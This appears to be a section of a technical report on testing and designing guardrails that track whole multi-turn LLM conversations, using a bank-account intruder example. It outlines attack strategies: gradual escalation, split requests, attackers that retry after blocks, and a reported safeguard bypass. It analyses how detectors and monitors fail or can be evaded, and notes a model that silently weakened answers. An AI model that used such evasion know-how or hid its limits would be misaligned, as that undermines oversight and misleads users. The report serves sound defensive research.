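Only GuardSet-X tests guardrails on harmless conversations, and its conversations are finished transcripts. The sets of users who would suffer from a jumpy guardrail are missing from every live test in the table. (Google's experiments on Gemini are an exception, with harmless lookalike conversations of which the selected probe flagged about one in nine.)

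OpenAI separately tested Astra with its safeguards on. Its automated attackers could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which outsiders can't. One measured part of this work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours on the tested model alone. When rating a jailbreak, OpenAI also measures whether the model remains capable under it. This is useful because a jailbreak that gets past the guardrail but leaves the model unable to write working code does little harm.

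### Success over many attempts

For its multi-turn jailbreak test, OpenAI reports worst-case success. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*. If the attempts are independent and the model withstands each one with probability *p*, then

P(withstands all *n*) = *pⁿ*

| Attempts | *p* = 99% | *p* = 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.9% |
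| 10 | 90.4% | 99.0% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 90.5% |
| 400 | 1.8% | 67.0% |

A model that withstands 99% of attempts to break it has an even chance of failing at least once in 69 attempts. A high success rate on single messages can therefore be poor protection against someone who has a few hours to keep trying.

Real attempts aren't independent. Suppose attacks never succeed on half of the harmful tasks and succeed 2% of the time on the other half. The average success rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts per task, the model has resisted every attack on 57% of tasks, compared with 37% if the rate were 1% on every task. If attackers repeat the same attack, differences between tasks can only slow the decline in this share, but attackers who learn from each failure can speed it up.

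Repeated attempts can make an attack more likely to succeed. In a test of instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, the OpenAI system card gives an attack success rate of 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol over 15 attempts per scenario. If the attempts were independent and the scenarios equally hard, these rates would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt.

In OpenAI's tests of mental health conversations with simulated users, the score is the share of the assistant's messages that comply with policy, so a conversation with 19 good replies and one terrible one scores 95%. SafeDialBench would give the same conversation the score of its worst reply. Neither rule is wrong, but comparing the two scores would badly mislead a reader.

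### What a sound conversation test needs

A test of the bank's guardrail could start with the two conversations about the aunt. The tester playing the intruder, whether a person or a model, should be free to react to each reply. Scripted messages are useful for checking that old weaknesses stay fixed, but their results understate the risk from an attacker who adapts. In Fable 5's launch tests, for example, the model complied with none of one partner's harmful single-turn cyber requests, even with 30 public jailbreak techniques, yet the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. If the attacker is a model, the testing software also has to detect when that model refuses to attack.

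A test needs to pair each attack with a harmless conversation of about the same length and on the same subject, such as the carer's for the intruder's. Otherwise a guard could score well by flagging long conversations, or any conversation about somebody else's account. GuardSet-X builds its safe examples in roughly this way, by keeping the topic and reversing the intent.

Tests should also use live harmless users, because a fixed transcript can't show how one false alarm leads to others. A carer whom the guardrail wrongly stops will probably explain, insist and say it's urgent, as the attackers in Sheoran and Hao's study did. A guardrail that treats persistence as a warning sign may be right about attackers but also stop the carer repeatedly.

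The test should also record when the guardrail acts. For each harmful conversation, reviewers can mark the earliest turn at which a careful reader of the history would step in, then count the turns from there until the guardrail flags the conversation. In the intruder example, that earliest turn is the fifth, when the user admits that the aunt must not find out. The results have to include missed conversations, because otherwise a guardrail that catches half of the attacks immediately and misses the rest appears faster than one that catches them all a turn late. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's own behaviour has improved in a related way, and that it tends to raise concerns about a request's end goal earlier in a conversation.

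Testers can measure what a guardrail contributes by running the system with and without it and logging which layer stopped each attack. OpenAI does something similar for conversations about self-harm and violence, running them with and without a safeguard that adds signals from other conversations. With a live attacker, the two runs soon diverge, so testers have to compare averages over many conversations.

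Two guardrails are comparable only at the same false alarm rate, which for conversations should be the share of harmless conversations interrupted at least once. By the same formula as for repeated attempts, a guard that wrongly flags 1% of harmless turns would interrupt about 18% of harmless 20-turn conversations if its errors were independent. Testers should set the threshold on one collection of harmless conversations and measure the false alarm rate on another, which has to be large. If a guard flags none of 300 harmless conversations, its true rate could be as high as 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1%, the level at which Anthropic compared its classifiers, takes about 3,000 conversations.

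## Guardrails that track a whole conversation

When the bank's guard checks the sixth message, it needs information from the fifth to tell the intruder from the carer. The application can send the guard the whole history or a shortened version, or the guard can keep a few numbers that it updates after each turn. The choice affects how much computation each check takes and which clues are still available at the sixth turn.

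### Re-reading everything

Suppose a conversation has 20 turns, each with 300 tokens of message and reply. A guard that starts afresh every time processes 300 tokens at the first turn, 600 at the second and 6,000 at the last. The total is

300 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 300 × 210 = 63,000 tokens

A guard that stores its intermediate results between turns, as an exchange classifier does within a reply, processes each token once, for a total of 6,000. A guard that starts over at each turn processes (*n* + 1)/2 times as many tokens over *n* turns, or 10.5 times as many for 20 turns and 50.5 times as many for 100.

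This kind of caching requires the operator to keep the stored results in memory between the customer's messages, even during long breaks. If the application trims or summarises old turns, the guard has to reprocess the conversation from the first change onward. Late turns also still take more computation than early ones, because the guard relates each new token to all the tokens before it.

A guard that re-reads the whole transcript can still miss the clues in it. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested guards on attacks that spread a harmful aim over ordinary-looking questions. Llama Guard 3 missed 99.8% of the attacks, even when given the whole dialogue and the reply that the main model was about to send. Qwen3Guard, in strict mode, missed 78.8% and also stopped 13.7% of harmless dialogues on similar subjects.

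### Keeping only the user's messages

*Defensive M2S* (Kim, 2026) shortens the history by removing the assistant's replies. The method, "multi-turn to single-turn" (M2S), puts the user's messages into one list and trains a guard on such lists. The bank conversation becomes six short lines.

On SafeDialBench, the set of prepared dialogues described earlier, this reduced the average input from 3,231 tokens to 173, or by 94.6%. Applied to the 20-turn example, the same ratio would reduce 63,000 tokens to about 3,400. Caching the full text already reduces them to 6,000 without discarding anything, so an operator who can cache has less to gain. (Caching the list as well would bring the total to about 320.)

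Kim also reports that training the compressed guard takes 169,000 tokens, 93 times fewer than the 15.7 million for a full-history guard. Nearly half of the larger figure is for generating assistant replies to the attackers' messages. The rest assumes that the full-history guard trains on each conversation once per turn, while the compressed guard trains on it only once. If the replies already existed and the full-history guard trained on one full transcript per conversation, it would use less than ten times as many tokens as the compressed guard.

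The table gives recall on 2,037 dialogues, averaged over three training runs. The three compressed formats contain the same messages and differ only in layout.

| Guard | Full conversation | List with hyphens | Numbered list | Laid out as Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |

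Compression helped one guard and hurt two. Replacing hyphens with numbers lowered Qwen3Guard's score by 60 points, which is hard to explain if the guard had learned to follow a user's intent. The test also gives no false positive rate to set beside Qwen3Guard's 93.8%, because every dialogue in it is an attack. Kim measured false alarms for Llama Guard on a smaller set that included 93 harmless conversations. Llama Guard caught 98% of the attacks in that set and wrongly flagged one or two conversations. This is encouraging, but both the guard and the test were different.

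The method assumes that most of the evidence is in the user's messages. In the bank example, the decisive evidence is in the fifth message, which the list keeps. However, the list doesn't show whether the assistant answered the question about notices in the fourth turn. An answer would have told an intruder whether the aunt would find out.

Other evidence suggests that this loss matters. Anthropic switched to exchange classifiers, which read the request and reply together, because some attacks looked harmless when the two were read separately. The gradient-based detector that ignored replies rated escalating attacks as safer than ordinary chat. Kim acknowledges that replies may show the assistant starting to comply.

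In a comparison by Shen and colleagues, GPT-5.2 caught more attacks when it saw less of the conversation. It missed 41% of attacks when prompted to judge only the user's messages, and 79% when given the replies as well, with a different prompt. The first prompt asked whether the messages together were leading towards a harmful goal, and the second asked whether the latest exchange produced harmful content. The first version also stopped about twice as many harmless dialogues (35% against 17%). The difference in prompts probably mattered more than the missing replies, so the result is weak evidence for compression and a reason to choose prompts carefully.

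### Keeping a running score

A guard can also reduce the history to a few numbers. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, use the term Conversational Risk Accumulation (CRA) for harm that builds up over turns that each look acceptable. They track three signals:

- **Drift** compares a vector for the user's opening purpose, *e*₀, with one for the conversation at turn *t*: *S*₁ = 1 − cos(*e*₀, *e_t*).
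- **Accumulation**, *S*₂, measures how much the assistant has disclosed about each person or organisation, weighted by sensitivity. It squares the share of known attributes, so revealing three of a person's six listed attributes counts as 0.25 and revealing all six counts as 1.
- **Compliance**, *S*₃, is the slope of the assistant's refusals over the last six turns with its sign reversed. It rises when the assistant refuses less and less.

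After rescaling drift and compliance to between 0 and 1, the simplest version adds the signals up:

CRA(*t*) = 0.35 × *S*₁ + 0.45 × *S*₂ + 0.20 × *S*₃

By default, the guardrail issues a warning at a score of 0.45. Suppose that by the sixth turn of the bank conversation, rescaled drift is 0.4 and accumulation is 0.1. The assistant has refused nothing, so its slope is 0, which rescales to 0.5. The score is 0.14 + 0.045 + 0.10, or about 0.29, so the guardrail gives no warning. The carer's score would be almost the same, because the subject, the disclosures and the lack of refusals are the same. None of the three signals measures whether the user is hiding something from the aunt or holds a power of attorney.

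Mishra and colleagues keep this formula for diagnosis and recommend a small trained network, CRA-Net. At each turn it takes in eight numbers, *x_t*, which include the three signals, the length of the reply and the score from an ordinary single-turn filter. It combines them with its state from the previous turn:

*h_t* = GRU(*x_t*, *h*_(*t*−1))

*p_t* = sigmoid(*w* · *h_t* + *b*)

The state *h_t* is a list of 128 numbers, however long the conversation gets, and *p_t* is the estimated risk so far. A GRU (gated recurrent unit) is a standard component that learns how much of the old state to keep.

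The network takes a fifth of a millisecond for an eight-turn conversation, but computing its three input signals takes far longer. The published implementation still recomputes them from all the text so far at each turn, which takes 73 milliseconds per turn in an eight-turn conversation and 1,743 in one of 128 turns. For comparison, the smallest Llama Guard 3 processed a whole eight-turn transcript in 84 milliseconds. Updating the signals from the new turn alone would avoid most of the recomputation.

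To test the approach, Mishra and colleagues generated 1,200 eight-turn conversations from templates. Half were attacks, and half were "benign twins", harmless conversations of the same length on a similar topic. Each attack split a forbidden request into pieces, wore down the assistant's refusals or collected facts about a person. For a second version of the test, a language model reworded the templates.

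The table shows the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random twin (0.5 is guessing) and the share of twins flagged at a threshold set to catch 90% of attacks. CRA-Net DA is a version of CRA-Net trained with a penalty for revealing in its state which kind of attack it is processing.

| Detector | Ranking, original | Ranking, reworded | Twins flagged, original | Twins flagged, reworded |
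|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 0.60 | 0.57 | 67% | 73% |
| CRA-Net | 0.99 | 0.83 | 1% | 43% |
| CRA-Net DA | 0.92 | 0.92 | 29% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini, whole transcript | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |

CRA-Net performed worse after rewording because it had partly memorised the templates. On the original test, it raised the alarm an average of 1.8 turns before the end of an attack, compared with 3.7 turns for CRA-Net DA. The earlier warning is less impressive because CRA-Net DA also flagged 29% of the harmless twins in that test, and a detector that flags conversations more readily will also flag attacks earlier.

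GPT-4o-mini's perfect score suggests that the twins are easy to recognise from the text. For example, one attack collects facts about a private person, while its twin asks about Marie Curie or Alan Turing. A small Qwen3Guard also separated attacks from twins almost perfectly on a later version of the test with more kinds of attack, but a larger Qwen3Guard missed most attacks in Shen and colleagues' test. The carer and the intruder are much more like the cases in Shen and colleagues' test.

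### When the detector counts turns

A conversation guard can score very well without using the content of any message. Mishra and colleagues found this in CoSafe, a public collection of 1,800 conversations. All 750 of its gradual attacks have three user turns, and all 1,050 comparison conversations have one, so counting turns separates the two groups perfectly. The simple CRA formula scored 0.9999, which looks like near-perfect detection but could reflect the number of turns alone.

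They then compared the same attacks with 132 harmless conversations that also had three user turns. The formula's score fell to 0.08, far worse than guessing. People chatting normally change the subject more than attackers do, so the drift signal gave the harmless conversations higher risk scores. A threshold taken from CoSafe flagged every one of 120 ordinary conversations.

Smaller differences in conversation length can also mislead. Researchers can easily check for this by reporting how well the number of turns alone predicts the label, alongside the guard's result.

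In a further test, Mishra and colleagues used 750 attacks from CoSafe and 222 ordinary chats from another collection, all with three user turns. CRA-Net, trained only on synthetic conversations, had a ranking score of 0.92. Although the conversations had the same number of turns, part of that score may reflect differences in style, because the attacks and chats came from different sources. At the threshold chosen on synthetic data, CRA-Net caught only 21% of the attacks, with a false positive rate of 1.8%.

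Unfamiliar kinds of attack were even harder to detect. Mishra and colleagues trained CRA-Net on two of the three kinds of attack and tested it on the third. Its ranking was perfect for attacks that wear down refusals, slightly worse than guessing for split-up requests (0.45) and completely reversed for fact collection (0.00). The reversal occurred because the program that extracts names recognises Marie Curie more readily than an invented private person, so the harmless twins appeared to disclose more. Training on four kinds of attack instead of two raised the average score on the one left out from 0.38 to 0.63, which is still too low to rely on.

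### Choosing the moment to act

A single label for a whole conversation doesn't tell a guard when to step in. Shen and colleagues built TurnGate to find the first turn at which the conversation, including the reply about to go out, would contain enough information to carry out a harmful aim. If Suff(*x_t*, *g*) is 1 when the text *x_t* is enough to achieve the aim *g*, that turn is

*t** = the smallest *t* for which Suff(*x_t*, *g*) = 1

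If this never happens, *t** is infinite and the guard should never block. The guard doesn't receive *g* and has to infer it from the conversation.

In the intruder's conversation, TurnGate should pass the first five replies if none of them helps much with getting in. At the sixth turn, it should block the pending reply if it lists the steps for resetting the aunt's password, but pass a refusal. The reply to the carer explains how to register a power of attorney and should pass.

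This target suits information that is dangerous once assembled, such as a chemical procedure. It suits the bank case less well, because a bank employee would want to act on the intruder's fifth message at once, whatever the assistant was about to answer. TurnGate also has to wait for the complete reply, so a service that streams its text would have to hold the text back.

Shen and colleagues made their training data with an attacking program that tried several possible next questions, continued from the useful answers and went back when it met a refusal. After each answer, a judge model determined whether the program had enough information, and if it did, the dialogue ended at that turn. A second model checked the labels, including whether the information was still insufficient one turn earlier. The program pursued 400 harmful requests about chemistry and cybersecurity and 400 harmless ones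 with similar vocabulary, 20 times each, which gave 16,000 dialogues.

People can also label turns. *SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) describes 2,177 attack dialogues in which human raters marked whether each turn showed attack intent and rated its severity from 0 to 10. The raters knew the attacker's aim from the start, which makes their labels more consistent, but they may have seen intent in an opening question that gave no fair reason to object at the time.

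TurnGate is a Qwen3 model with four billion parameters that outputs one token, block or pass. Supervised training came first, then reinforcement learning with a reward at each turn:

| | Before *t** | At *t** | Harmless dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Reward | Large enough penalty to discourage misses | Reward for an uninterrupted dialogue |
| Block | Penalty, smaller close to *t** | Reward | Penalty |

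One scoring rule gives partial credit for blocking too early. If the correct turn to block is *t**, a block at an earlier turn *η* scores *η*/*t**, so blocking at turn 4 when *t** is 6 scores 0.67. TurnGate's *Experimental Evaluation* (2026) uses this rule for its overall score, with full credit for blocking at the correct turn and none for a miss.

The next table shows how the guards divided the test dialogues. The last three columns cover attacks and add up to 100%, apart from rounding.

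| Guard | Harmless dialogues passed | Attacks missed | Stopped too early | Stopped at the right turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 86.3% | 78.8% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5.2, user messages only | 64.8% | 41.2% | 29.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen3, trained on whole-dialogue labels | 60.9% | 8.9% | 62.9% | 28.2% |
| TurnGate after supervised training | 84.0% | 37.9% | 27.8% | 34.3% |
| TurnGate, finished | 83.4% | 17.7% | 40.9% | 41.4% |

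The model trained on whole-dialogue labels missed the fewest attacks because it blocked early and often, but it also interrupted 39% of harmless dialogues. Training on turn-level labels avoided much of this unnecessary blocking.

Reinforcement learning then reduced TurnGate's misses by 20 percentage points. About a third of that gain came from stopping attacks at the right turn, and the rest came from stopping them too early. Stopping a real attack early does little harm, but a guardrail that steps in sooner may also stop harmless conversations. In this case, the share of harmless dialogues that TurnGate let through fell only slightly, by less than a percentage point.

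TurnGate blocked one in six harmless dialogues, a rate Shen and colleagues call low. The dialogues were deliberately difficult, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower, but a chemistry teacher's questions may closely resemble them. The test used only about 60 harmful and 60 harmless requests, each repeated in up to 20 versions, so the figures are less precise than the number of dialogues suggests.

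TurnGate did much worse on a subject missing from its training. When trained on chemistry alone, it missed 50% of cybersecurity attacks, compared with 21% for a version trained on cybersecurity. When trained on cybersecurity alone, it missed 41% of chemistry attacks, compared with 12% for a version trained on chemistry. Shen and colleagues call the decline moderate, but it seems larger than that. An operator concerned about something else, such as account fraud, would probably need its own labelled dialogues.

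### Reasoning about where the conversation is heading

A language model can also be asked directly what the user seems to be trying to do. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, do this around an existing model, with no training. One prompt rates the newest message from 1 to 5. Another judges whether the history shows malicious intent, and a third judges whether the assistant's last reply may have helped towards harm. A formula combines the answers:

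*F* = *R* + (1 − (*R* − 1)/4) × *H*

*R* is the rating of the newest message, and *H* is a number that increases if the history or the last reply looked bad. THRD answers normally if *F* is at most 2, answers with extra safety instructions if *F* is above 2 but no more than 3.5, and refuses if *F* is higher. It adds a further penalty if the score has not fallen over three turns.

Suppose the intruder's bad history gives *H* = 2, and the request to get into the aunt's account today is rated 3. For the intruder, *F* is 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4, and THRD refuses. The carer's history looks innocent, so *H* is 0, *F* is 3 and the carer gets a careful answer. The history counts most when the newest message looks harmless, which is a sensible response to attackers who keep every message mild. If the intruder's message had been rated only 1, the history would still have raised *F* from 1 to 3.

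THRD checks replies after the user receives them, so this check can't stop a bad answer, but it makes the next turn harder for the user. Once THRD refuses a message, it refuses every later message in the conversation.

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) instead retrains the answering model, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. It is therefore not a guardrail in this report's sense, and a bank that rents its model couldn't add it. Before each answer, the model writes down any signs of manipulation, such as gradual escalation or a claim of authority. It then makes the best case for an innocent reading and for a harmful one, scores both from 1 to 10, and rates the risk from 1 to 5. It answers normally at a risk rating of 1 or 2, answers cautiously at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5.

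The bank conversation suits this method well. Up to the fourth turn, the user could plausibly be either a worried relative or a thief. The admission in the fifth turn makes the innocent explanation hard to believe, while the mention of dementia and a power of attorney supports it.

Miah and colleagues trained TRACE on 4,000 attack conversations from five automated methods, 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 on sensitive but harmless subjects. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the example reasoning for them. In the reinforcement learning that followed, the penalty was 0.4 for rating a conversation one step too safe and 0.2 for rating it one step too risky.

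Both methods greatly reduced successful attacks by programs that react to the model's answers. Ma and colleagues tested two such programs on two small models. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 73% and 100% of the time. With THRD, they succeeded between 0.2% and 4.0% of the time. TRACE reduced the average success rate over seven attack methods from 74.9% to 14.5%, while the best competing defence reduced it to 31.4%. These figures don't show that THRD is better than TRACE, because the two were tested with different attacks, judges and models. All the protected models are small and old, and a current commercial model would refuse more of these attacks by itself.

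THRD's results suggest which parts matter. With the full system, one of the attacks on Llama 3 succeeded 1.6% of the time. That rose to 26% without the history check and to 17% without the check on replies. The history check already received the earlier replies, so checking specifically whether a reply had helped the user added some protection. This is further evidence against discarding replies.

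The order of the turns mattered much less. Shuffling the history raised attack success from 0.7% to 1.3% on one model and from 0.8% to 1.2% on the other. Ma and colleagues take this as confirmation that the history check uses turn order, but differences this small are weak support. THRD stopped most attacks at the second turn (56% on one model and 62% on the other) and nearly all by the third, so these tests provide little evidence about harm that builds up over twenty turns.

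THRD is slow. On a single consumer graphics card, its checks took about 15 seconds per turn with one model and 22 with the other, and the history check took most of that time. The check on replies can run while the user reads, but that saves only about two seconds. Better hardware would shorten the delay, but few bank customers would accept even a third of it. TRACE needs no separate guard, but the user has to wait while it writes its reasoning.

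The effect on harmless users is less clear. With THRD, one model refused 12.4% of the harmless messages in XSTest, up from 9.6%, and the other refused 18.8%, up from 16.0%. XSTest uses single messages, so these results don't show the effect of permanent refusal. If THRD misjudged the carer once, no explanation could reopen the conversation. Removing the permanent refusal rule raised attack success only from 1.6% to 5.2% in the same test, and a bank might well prefer to do without it. TRACE complied with 93.3% of requests on average in tests of needless refusal.

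### Gains that survive a live attacker

The results for Defensive M2S and the CRA detectors come only from prepared conversations. Mishra and colleagues describe evasion tests, but these alter finished attacks in fixed ways, and no attacker reacts to the detector.

TurnGate did worse against a live attacker than on stored dialogues. Shen and colleagues let the program that had generated the training data attack the protected model, using requests held back from training. After a block, the attacker could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another route. It succeeded on 26% of requests with one round of five attempts and on just under 68% with five rounds, compared with about 77% in five rounds against a prompted monitor that looked for the user's intention. Users have much the same freedom to go back if a service lets them edit earlier messages, or if they can start a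 new conversation and the operator keeps no memory between sessions.

TurnGate also lowered attack success in 10 of 12 categories from other test sets. One of the two categories where it didn't was malware and hacking, even though half of its training data was about cybersecurity. It also helped against a different attacking program, but not as much.

| Design | Result against a live attacker | Harmless cases tested |
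|---|---|---|
| Defensive M2S | None | 93 stored conversations, with Llama Guard only |
| CRA detectors | None | Benign twins and about 1,000 ordinary chats |
| TurnGate | 26% of attacks succeed after one round, just under 68% after five | Stored dialogues with similar vocabulary |
| THRD | 0.2–4.0% succeed | Single messages |
| TRACE | 14.5% succeed on average | Benchmarks of needless refusal |

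The live results for THRD and TRACE are also limited because their attackers, though they reacted to the answers they received, were designed to beat ordinary models rather than these defences. Ma and colleagues expect that attacks tuned to THRD's prompts or scoring could do better. TRACE's test was somewhat harder in one respect, because two of the seven attack methods were absent from its training.

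The best-supported benefit of checking the history together with the replies is therefore that it stops many more of today's automated attacks than checking each turn separately. No one has yet measured how often the same checks would interrupt a carer who is free to answer back, because the harmless conversations in all of these tests were written in advance.

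## What happens after a flag, and what is remembered between conversations

If the bank's guardrail wrongly flags the carer at the sixth turn, the harm depends on what the system does next. It can refuse outright, answer part of the request, ask a question, pause, hand the request to a weaker model, send the conversation to a human reviewer or restrict the account.

| Action | What the user learns | What happens at the next turn |
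|---|---|---|
| Refuse | The request crossed a line | The user can reword it, but the flagged message usually stays in the history |
| Answer the safe part | Little, unless the reply mentions the omission | The conversation continues normally |
| Ask for clarification | Which fact would change the answer | The user's reply becomes new evidence, true or not |
| Pause | A check is under way | The reply or task resumes or ends |
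| Use a weaker model | A different model answered, if the operator discloses it | The conversation may stay on the weaker model |
| Send to a reviewer | Usually nothing at first | Nothing changes until the reviewer decides |
| Restrict the account | A warning or an error | The restriction also applies to later conversations |

A refusal shows an attacker that a particular wording failed, while a partial answer reveals less. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how ChatGPT refuses the unsafe parts of a request and responds cautiously to the rest. The bank's assistant could do this by explaining only how to register a power of attorney.

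The assistant could also ask whether the user has legal authority over the aunt's account. The carer can answer in one extra turn, but the intruder would learn from the question what to claim, so asking helps only if the bank can check the answer.

OpenAI pauses chats and agents differently. In a chat, if a user may be breaking the rules, OpenAI may hold back the whole reply until it has run more checks. A separate monitor for GPT-6 Astra looks for agents that exceed their instructions. When this monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the task continues. A task run through the developer interface stops instead.

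A human reviewer can correct a classifier's mistakes, but usually too late to help with the current reply. Human review also means somebody reads a private conversation.

### How Claude Fable 5 hands over a request

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model. If a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. Fewer than 5% of sessions involved this fallback.

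Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* describes how fallback works in Claude's apps:

1. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory. A flag can therefore come from text that the user didn't write.
2. If they flag a request, the system runs it again on an Opus model in the same conversation.
3. The user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered.
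4. The conversation stays on Opus until the user selects Fable again. The original request is still in the history, so it may trigger another fallback unless the user edits it.

If users turn off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation, and they can edit the message or send it to a weaker model. On the developer interface, fallback is off by default, so a bank that hadn't configured it would receive a stopped response and have to handle it.

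The news article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 initially restricted help with AI research without telling users. After heavy criticism, Anthropic replaced this with a visible refusal or fallback. Hidden limits give attackers less feedback, but they are bad for honest researchers, who may mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model can do.

Fable 5 was available for three days before the US government applied export controls to it. Officials had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

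The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Flagged requests still fell back to Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user.

Anthropic has since changed which model answers on some subjects.

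| Subject | At launch | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8, for most requests | Opus 5, mainly for dual-use requests |
| Development of the most advanced language models | Limited help, with no notice | Opus 5, for a narrow set of tasks |
| Distillation | Opus 4.8 | No fallback for attempts to extract the model's reasoning |

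Many requests in virology and toxicology are dual-use, meaning they could serve either beneficial or harmful ends. Anthropic introduced the narrower biology rule in August, when it retrained the classifier on a rewritten constitution.

### What fallback saves and what it still gives away

Fallback harms honest users less than refusal does because they still get an answer. Suppose a Fable answer is worth 10 to a user and an Opus answer is worth 8. The user then loses 10 from a wrongful refusal but 2 from a wrongful fallback, so the classifier could raise five times as many false alarms for the same total loss to honest users. This helps explain how Anthropic could launch Fable 5 with almost all biology requests going to another model.

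The saving is much smaller for someone whose work needs Fable's full ability. Anthropic does not recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development. A false alarm can also cost the user money, because Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, including those flagged for biology. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

An attacker whose request falls back to Opus 5 also gets an answer, unless Opus refuses or its classifiers block the request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that Opus is less capable in biology, so it can't help a malicious user as much. Anybody can choose Opus directly, so fallback should add little to the risk Anthropic already accepts by offering it.

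The Amazon case only partly supports this argument. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable. In one case, Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The bypass therefore exposed no capability unique to Fable, but after a fallback, Opus might have given the same help.

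Opus may also do better in a fallback than it would alone, since it takes over in the same conversation and can build on Fable's earlier answers. Anthropic's launch tests of the cyber classifiers don't measure this effect, because Anthropic set Fable to block requests instead of passing them to Opus.

Developers also have to reassess the fallback model as models improve. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Opus 5.5 is capable enough in biology to need classifiers similar to Fable 5's. When these classifiers flag a request, Opus 5 answers instead.

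### Harm spread over sessions and accounts

Suppose the intruder asks on Monday whether the bank notifies customers about new logins, then uses another account on Thursday to ask what to do about a forgotten password. Many customers ask each question every day, and neither conversation contains the admission about the aunt. Even a guard that tracks a whole conversation perfectly would have no good reason to flag either one.

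OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes a user who combines individually permissible steps "across sessions, accounts, products, and tools". Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one works, and espionage or extortion campaigns that become visible only across many requests.

A thief using a company's credentials may look like one of its employees until somebody compares the thief's activity with the company's normal use.

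To see what an operator gains by remembering earlier flags, suppose it reviews any account with at least three flagged conversations in a month. Suppose also that each user has 50 conversations in that month and that flags occur independently.

| User | Chance of a flag in each conversation | Chance that an account reaches three flags |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customer | 1% | 1.4% |
| Legitimate security researcher | 10% | 89% |
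| Attacker with one account | 20% | 99.9% |
| Attacker with 25 accounts and two conversations on each | 20% | 0% |

The guard misses 80% of the first attacker's conversations, but the monthly count almost certainly exposes the account. The same rule also sends most security researchers to review, because their ordinary work keeps triggering the guard. The rule never catches the attacker with 25 accounts. To catch that attacker, the operator has to work out that one person controls them all, which requires more data about every user.

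OpenAI has published test results for some of its responses to this problem: safety context, stricter refusals and verified access for security work. OpenAI and Anthropic have described their other measures, including safety identifiers and new ways of storing data, but have not shown how much misuse these catch.

### Notes from earlier conversations

OpenAI's safety context links signals from separate conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes, called "safety summaries", about earlier signs of danger. If a user talks about wanting to hurt a colleague and later asks in a new chat how to find someone's work schedule, a note can change how ChatGPT interprets the request.

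OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, uses them only for serious safety concerns and does not treat them as general memory. When OpenAI announced the notes in May 2026, they covered suicide, self-harm and harm to others. It said it might explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

In difficult test cases spread over several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant increased by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. OpenAI doesn't report the starting rates, so a relative gain of 52% could mean a rise from 20% to about 30%, or from 60% to about 91%. OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to use context more carefully, so the notes may not account for the whole gain.

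The notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy in more than 4,000 evaluations. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistake in a note can carry over into later conversations. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes. This is good evidence that the notes do little harm to most people, but we can learn little from it about the few whose notes are wrong.

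### Restricting accounts

OpenAI also responds to patterns of biological, chemical and cyber misuse across an account. Warning signs include repeated attempts to chain exploits, which are methods of using software flaws. An account that reaches a risk threshold may get a deeper automated review and sometimes a manual one. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for verified access, remove advanced biology or cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban the account.

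Astra has a stricter refusal setting for higher-risk accounts, under which the model refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity requests it would normally answer. A similar setting for biology scored 0.977 out of 1 for safe responses, but this score doesn't measure how many legitimate requests the model refuses. OpenAI has also expanded the context its monitors use for high-risk users, but it has not explained how much earlier activity this includes or how many more attacks the monitors catch as a result.

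OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" and acknowledges that it may flag useful defensive work. Users can give a bad response a thumbs-down, but OpenAI warns that this does not immediately remove checks on the account. Users whose legitimate requests are repeatedly blocked have to contact support.

An account's record can also help the user. Anthropic uses "account trust signals" to reduce wrongful blocks on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, but does not list the signals.

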